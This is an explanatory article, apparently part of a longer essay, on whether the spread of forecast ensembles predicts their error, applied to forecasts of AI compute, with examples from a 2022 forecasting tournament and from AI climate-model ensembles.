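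The range also leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions that the scenarios share. In all three, electricity use at existing sites grows 10% a year, from the original 118 terawatt-hours to 209 by 2030. At 15% a year, it would reach 273, and the difference of 64 terawatt-hours is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest scenarios.

A forecaster who has no probabilities for the scenarios can still average different models within each scenario. For example, three models could each estimate China's compute if Beijing approves H200 imports and again if it refuses. The forecaster would then combine the three estimates for each scenario into a separate ensemble.

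## Testing whether ensemble spread predicts error

Forecasters often use an ensemble's spread to judge its likely error, which can involve either of two claims. The first is that the spread equals the typical error on average over many forecasts. The second is that forecasts with a wider spread tend to have larger errors, so users should trust the ensemble less when its members disagree more.

The error is the difference between the ensemble's mean and the outcome. For growth forecasts, it is on a natural logarithmic scale, so an error of 0.2 means the forecast missed by about 20%.

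Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose an ensemble's spread is 0.4 in quiet years and 0.2 in years with a new export rule, while its typical error is 0.2 in quiet years and 0.4 in years with a new rule. If half the years are quiet, the average squared spread and the average squared error are both 0.10, so the first claim is true. But the spread is smallest when the error is largest, so anyone who trusted the ensemble more when its members agreed would be misled. Conversely, a spread that is always half the typical error is too narrow on average but still shows which forecasts are less reliable, and doubling it would make it match the typical error.

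### The truth as one more member

Weather forecasters test the first claim with a ratio of spread to error:

ratio = √[(M + 1) / M × average variance / average squared error]

The variance of an ensemble with M members is the sum of the members' squared distances from their mean, divided by M − 1. A ratio of spread to error of 1 supports the claim that spread predicts error, and a ratio below 1 means the ensemble is too narrow.

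The factor (M + 1) / M follows from assuming that the truth and the M ensemble members are independent draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². The truth varies around the distribution's mean with variance σ², and the ensemble mean varies around it with variance σ²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is the sum of the two, σ² × (M + 1) / M. The correction raises the spread, measured as a standard deviation, by 1% for a weather ensemble of 50 members and by 15% for a compute ensemble of three.

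Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, give a more general condition, that the truth must be exchangeable with the ensemble members. This means that swapping the truth with any member would leave the overall statistics unchanged. The truth and the members must therefore have the same long-run average and vary equally from case to case, and each member must correlate with the truth as strongly as it does with the other members. Compute forecasts are most likely to fail the last requirement, because two forecasts based on Epoch AI's database may agree with each other much more closely than either agrees with the outcome.

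If the truth is exchangeable with the M members, it is equally likely to take any position when we sort all M + 1 values. It therefore falls outside the members' range with probability 2 / (M + 1). For the earlier ensemble of 27-fold, 46-fold and 125-fold growth, that probability is one half, so a single outcome outside the range would be weak evidence against the ensemble. Weather forecasters plot how often the truth takes each position over many forecasts in a chart called a rank histogram. If the truth comes first or last too often, the ensemble is usually too narrow.

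### What shared errors do to the ratio

Suppose M members are unbiased, each has an error variance of s², and every pair of errors has the correlation r. We can split each error into a part that all members share, with variance r × s², and a part of the member's own, with variance (1 − r) × s². The shared part moves all members together, so it doesn't affect how far apart they are. The expected variance within the ensemble is therefore:

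expected variance = s² × (1 − r)

Averaging the members shrinks their own errors but leaves the shared one untouched:

expected squared error of the mean = s² × [r + (1 − r) / M]

A higher correlation lowers the spread and raises the error. If the members also share a bias b, the squared error grows by b², while the spread stays the same. The table shows results for five members with s = 0.3. The last column adds a shared bias of 0.3, which makes every forecast about 35% too high on average.

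| Correlation r | Spread | Spread with size correction | Error | Error with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

If the members' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out in the mean, so the ensemble's spread is more than twice the mean's error. With a correlation of 0.8, the error is twice the uncorrected spread. Without bias, the corrected spread matches the error only when the correlation is 0.5, whatever the number of members. Exchangeability implies this correlation in the simple case where the members and the truth are independent draws from the same distribution. Each member's error is then its own deviation from the center minus the truth's deviation, which all members share and which contributes half the error's variance.

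The first row also contains a false pass. With independent errors and a shared bias of 0.3, the corrected spread and the error are both 0.33. The ensemble passes the test on average because the bias happens to raise the error enough to match a spread that is too wide.

Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between language models on yes-or-no questions. Three unbiased members with that correlation would have a ratio of 0.60, which gives a rough idea of how far shared error can lower the ratio. The correlation between forecasts of compute may be quite different.

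Even a correlation of 0.5 supports only the first claim. If s and r are the same for every forecast and the errors are normally distributed, the spread varies between forecasts only by chance and contains no information about the size of each forecast's error. The second claim can be true only if some situations are harder to forecast than others and the members disagree more in those situations.

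### Compute forecasts in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included one of the few large-group forecasts of AI compute that we can now compare with what happened. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risks answered questions and debated them in teams. One question asked how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

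In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar inferred a growth rate from the tournament participants' answers for 2024 and 2050, since they weren't asked for one directly. The ranges, based on the median 5th-percentile and median 95th-percentile answers, were 6.4% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. A model by Epoch AI had an 80% interval of 34% to 91%.

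These ranges can't serve as 90% intervals for growth. Suppose someone's interval for spending was $10 million to $100 million for 2024 and $100 million to $1 billion for 2050. Both ends grow tenfold, so the inferred range of growth has no width, even though this person is unsure how fast spending will grow. The ranges also average growth over 26 years, so they could miss fast early growth. They are better evidence of what participants expected than of how uncertain they were.

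The dollar amounts are easier to check. The superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, therefore judged the superforecasters' median inaccurate more than a year before the forecast was due.

Dean's estimate of 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for OpenAI in 2024 gives a rough cost for later runs. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) cost about $83 million, more than either median, and Grok 4 (July 2025) cost about $1.1 billion. The superforecasters' median answers imply that spending would double every 8.4 years and reach about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 seems to have passed that figure 25 years early, unless xAI got at least 3.6 times as much computing per dollar as OpenAI had the year before.

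Epoch's faster trend was also too slow. Growth of 91% a year from $60 million in 2023 gives only about $220 million for 2025. Epoch described its inputs as extrapolations, not as its staff's overall view.

Many forecasters wrote that they started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, which may explain part of their shared error. Teams noted that training costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that large technology companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. All of them also stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT set off the investment boom. Forecasters who rely on the same recent figures and miss the same event can agree closely and still be far off.

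The samples were also small for a tournament of this size. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions about AI inputs, and only five or six of those experts specialized in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes official outcomes for some of the tournament's other questions. The two groups' median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. Treated as a two-member ensemble, the groups have a corrected spread of a factor of 1.2, but their midpoint missed by a factor of 1.9. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the spread is a factor of 1.7, and the midpoint missed by a factor of 44. The institute picked these questions as examples of surprises, so they exaggerate how badly spread usually predicts error.

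Both groups expected too much progress in these climate technologies and too little in AI. Superforecasters had given the observed results on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. A correction for optimism based on the climate questions would have made the AI forecasts worse.

Long-standing disagreement between forecasters doesn't show that their errors are independent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion didn't bring two groups of forecasters materially closer in their views. Both groups still underestimated AI progress.

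The spread of people's best guesses also leaves out each person's own uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey of AI forecasts, experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation. A forecaster who measured only the disagreement would get a standard deviation about 29% too small, even if the total variation were right.

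### What weather and climate ensembles show

Weather centers can check thousands of forecasts, so they have found problems that a compute forecaster with a handful of outcomes would not notice. Dirkson and Buehner show that even an unbiased ensemble can have spread that matches its error on average because two faults cancel out.

For example, suppose forecasts of yearly growth in chip sales swing 1.5 times as widely as actual growth does. In a large ensemble whose members have correlations of 0.7 with each other and 0.63 with actual growth, spread and error are equal, but the forecasts are too high in booms and too low in slumps. By the same equations, moving each ensemble mean 40% of the way back toward the long-run average would cut its mean squared error by 37%, but this can't be seen from the ratio. Dirkson and Buehner warn that adjusting an ensemble to improve the ratio can make the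 forecasts worse.

They propose checking separately whether the forecasts are biased, whether they vary as much as the truth, and whether the ensemble members correlate with the truth as strongly as with each other. A compute forecaster has enough data for a crude version of the first check. If six independent errors all have the same sign, the forecasts are probably biased, since unbiased forecasts would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

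Models that learn from the same data tend to agree. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five AI climate models with five conventional ones based on physical equations. For monthly temperatures over land, the variance between models was 0.73 squared degrees for the AI ensemble and 2.18 for the conventional one. The AI models had all learned from the same reconstruction of past weather, which probably explains much of their agreement.

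The AI ensemble was too narrow. The conventional ensemble was too wide by a larger margin and had larger biases, so the greater disagreement among its members didn't make it better. Compute models fitted to the same chip sales would agree about past growth for the same reason the AI models agreed.

Drawing many parameter values for one model doesn't solve the problem. In *Decomposing Ensemble Spread in Lorenz '96 With Learned Stochastic Parameterizations*, Kühbacher, Crommelin and Kilbertus (2026) fitted a curve to part of a simplified atmosphere and built an ensemble by varying only the curve's four coefficients. With plenty of data, they estimated the coefficients so precisely that this source of spread almost vanished, even though the simulated atmosphere still varied around the curve. A longer record of chip sales would narrow an ensemble of growth rates in the same way.

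Kühbacher and colleagues got a better match between spread and error with random disturbances that persisted over time, as chip shortages do.

An ensemble can also forecast several quantities well one at a time and still get their combinations wrong. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained an AI model to forecast sea levels at eight places on the US East Coast. Its forecasts for each place were better than random draws from past records, but its forecasts of the differences between places were worse than random draws. In a simplified atmosphere, the gap remained even when they increased the training data from the equivalent of 0.7 years to 170 years.

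A large training run needs chips, power and money at the same time, so a compute forecast depends on how the three move together. Checking the forecasts for each separately wouldn't reveal a mistake in that relationship.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Testing the second claim means checking whether squared error rises with ensemble variance across many forecasts. In a perfectly reliable system with very large ensembles, the slope is 1. Spaeth and Roberts (2026) show in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* that small ensembles reduce the slope even when the forecasts are reliable. A few members give a noisy estimate of the true uncertainty, so many of the widest ensembles are wide only by chance, and their errors are smaller than their spread suggests.

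Spaeth and Roberts demonstrated this with 200,000 artificial forecasts, for which the truth really was one more draw from the same distribution as the members. For normally distributed members, the expected slope is:

slope = V / (V + N)

V is how much the true variance varies between forecasts, and N is the noise from estimating it with a limited number of members, both expressed as variances. In the paper's medium setting, the true variance typically differs from its average by about 26%. The formula then gives a slope of 0.89 with 250 members, 0.24 with 11 and 0.11 with five. A nearly flat relation between spread and error would therefore not be evidence against a five-member compute ensemble.

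With six independent forecasts, a correlation between spread and error must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. With 20 forecasts, it must exceed 0.44. Even perfect ensembles would rarely reach such values. In the Spaeth and Roberts setting where uncertainty varies most, the expected correlation between variance and squared error is 0.27 for five members. It would be only 0.41 with infinitely many members, because a single error can be small by luck even when the uncertainty is large. A forecaster needs roughly 100 independent outcomes for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27.

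Compute forecasters are far short of that number. By the earlier estimate, the 14 full quarters of chip sales carry about as much information as five independent ones, so nobody can currently test the second claim usefully for compute.

A high correlation from a few forecasts may also come from mixing forecasts of different lengths. Spread and error both tend to grow with the length of the forecast, so combining one-year and five-year forecasts can produce a strong correlation even if spread doesn't help predict which of two forecasts of the same length will have the larger error. A fair test compares forecasts of the same length.

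Large departures from the first claim can be detected with much less evidence. With six independent outcomes, normally distributed errors and five members, a ratio below about 0.63 is significant evidence at the 5% level that the ensemble is too narrow. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the ratio based on the expected values is 0.53, and the test would detect that the ensemble is too narrow about 64% of the time. It would usually miss an ensemble that is only 20% too narrow.

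### Tests with few outcomes

Hindcasts can provide some outcomes now, as long as the forecaster uses only data and rules for choosing ensemble members that were available at the time. Kumar and Manning's hindcast of model counts did not meet this condition.

The earlier fits to chip sales are a small example. With data up to the end of 2023, one line predicted sales of 20 million H100-equivalents for the third quarter of 2025, and another, fitted to a longer window, predicted 6.6 million. Their midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 11.5 million, and the corrected spread is a factor of 2.6. Actual sales were 3.9 million, so the midpoint was too high by a factor of 2.9.

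Spread and error are close here, but one case can't show that they generally match, and both lines missed in the same direction. The example also isn't a fair hindcast, because it uses estimates that Epoch published in January 2026.

Another option is to treat each model in turn as the truth. The simplest version, which compares the existing forecasts with each other, proves nothing about the first claim. This table does it for the three growth forecasts, treating one as the outcome and the other two as the ensemble:

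| Treated as the truth | Corrected spread of the other two | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 27-fold | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| 46-fold | 1.33 | 0.23 |
| 125-fold | 0.46 | 1.27 |

When each ensemble member is treated as the truth in turn, the average squared spread equals the average squared error, apart from rounding. This holds for any set of numbers, because the procedure makes the truth exchangeable with the members.

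In a more useful version, the forecaster uses one model to generate an artificial history, with realistic gaps and errors, and fits the other models to it. If the history comes from an S-curve at a third of its ceiling, for example, sales can at most triple, but an exponential model with 2.5-fold annual growth would predict a nearly 16-fold rise over three years. The forecaster can repeat this for as many independent cases as needed to check whether the ensemble's intervals contain the outcome as often as they should. The results are a best case, since the real world may differ from every model in the set.

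Forecasters should score hindcasts with a proper score, which is a rule that gives forecasters their best expected result when they report what they really believe. Judging by spread and error alone would let a forecaster pass by making inaccurate forecasts with suitably wide intervals. A common proper score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble it equals:

CRPS = average distance from members to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

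The second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose one ensemble predicts −0.1, 0 and 0.1 and another predicts −1, 0 and 1. If the outcome is 0, the narrow ensemble scores 0.02 and the wide one 0.22. If the outcome is 1, the narrow ensemble scores 0.96 and the wide one 0.56. Over many forecasts, the ensemble whose width better matches the typical size of the errors does better.

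Scores are most informative when compared with a simple baseline, such as last year's growth rate continuing. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat trend extrapolation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat extrapolation either. If a compute ensemble can't beat a fitted line in hindcasts, there is little reason to trust its spread.

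Howard and Barnes recommend using more than one score to evaluate forecasts of several quantities together. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several quantities, was barely sensitive to the problem with their sea-level forecasts. The variogram score, which compares the forecast differences between pairs of quantities with the observed differences, detected it. A compute forecaster could use the variogram score to check whether an ensemble captures how far chip supply and data center power diverge.

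Adding a forecast with a different structure to an ensemble can reveal missing uncertainty before any outcome is known. For example, an ensemble of three exponential trends, growing 4-fold, 5-fold and 6-fold a year, forecasts 64-fold, 125-fold and 216-fold growth over three years, with a spread of a factor of 1.8. Adding the supply-limited forecast of 27-fold growth raises the spread to 2.5. The three trends agreed partly because none of them included a supply limit.

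Adding a poor model would also widen the ensemble, so extra width alone isn't an improvement. A new model should use different evidence, such as factory output instead of past training runs, and the forecaster should check whether including it improves the ensemble's score in hindcasts.

### After a policy change

If hindcasts show that an ensemble's spread has been about half its typical error, a forecaster could double the spread and expect reasonable intervals. This holds as long as the reasons for disagreement and error stay the same, but a new policy can change both.

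In the earlier example of a country that loses access to imported chips, models A and B made identical forecasts before the cut. Their spread was zero, so scaling it can't give a useful interval. After the cut, the models predict different responses from domestic chip makers, and past errors can't show how much to widen or narrow the new spread.

Spread may also grow for the wrong reasons. When Landsberg and colleagues raised sea temperatures by 2 degrees, beyond the conditions in the AI models' training data, the variance between the models' land temperatures roughly doubled. Part of the increase came from physically implausible responses, such as cooling over much of the world's land in some models. The wider spread was a useful warning that the models were outside their training conditions, but it wasn't a measured probability. Agreement between models isn't reassuring in such cases either,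 because models trained without data on a policy can all make the same wrong assumption about it.

A current example is ChinaTalk's interval for the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. The interval describes their use before the US rule of November 2026, so widening it would not show whether they will move to other countries, buy more domestic chips or do without the rented compute.

In such cases, the forecaster should report a separate range for each plausible response. Suppose that errors before the import cut were within a factor of 1.5 nine times out of ten, and that errors of that kind continue. The results for the fifth year would be:

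| | New compute, with range from past errors | Effect of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic makers don't respond (model A) | 54 (36 to 81) | −43% |
| Scarcity speeds up domestic production (model B) | 105 (70 to 158) | +12% |

The full range is 36 to 158. The forecaster can call it a "range across two models" but shouldn't call it a 90% interval, because the past errors don't show how likely each response is or whether the true response lies between the two or outside them. Anyone who wants a single interval has to assign probabilities to the models and should state that these are judgments.

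The estimated effect of the policy needs its own range, separate from the range for total compute, because some errors cancel out when the forecasts with and without the cut are compared. If the starting estimate of all chip supply is 20% too high, both forecasts are 20% too high, but the percentage effect doesn't change. An error about how domestic makers respond doesn't cancel out, because it affects only the forecast with the cut.

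Once results under the new rule arrive, the forecaster should score them separately from earlier ones. If the ensemble's spread-to-error ratio was 0.9 over ten years of open trade and 0.4 over the first three years under the new rule, a pooled average would make the ensemble look only moderately narrow and hide how badly it had done since the rule changed.
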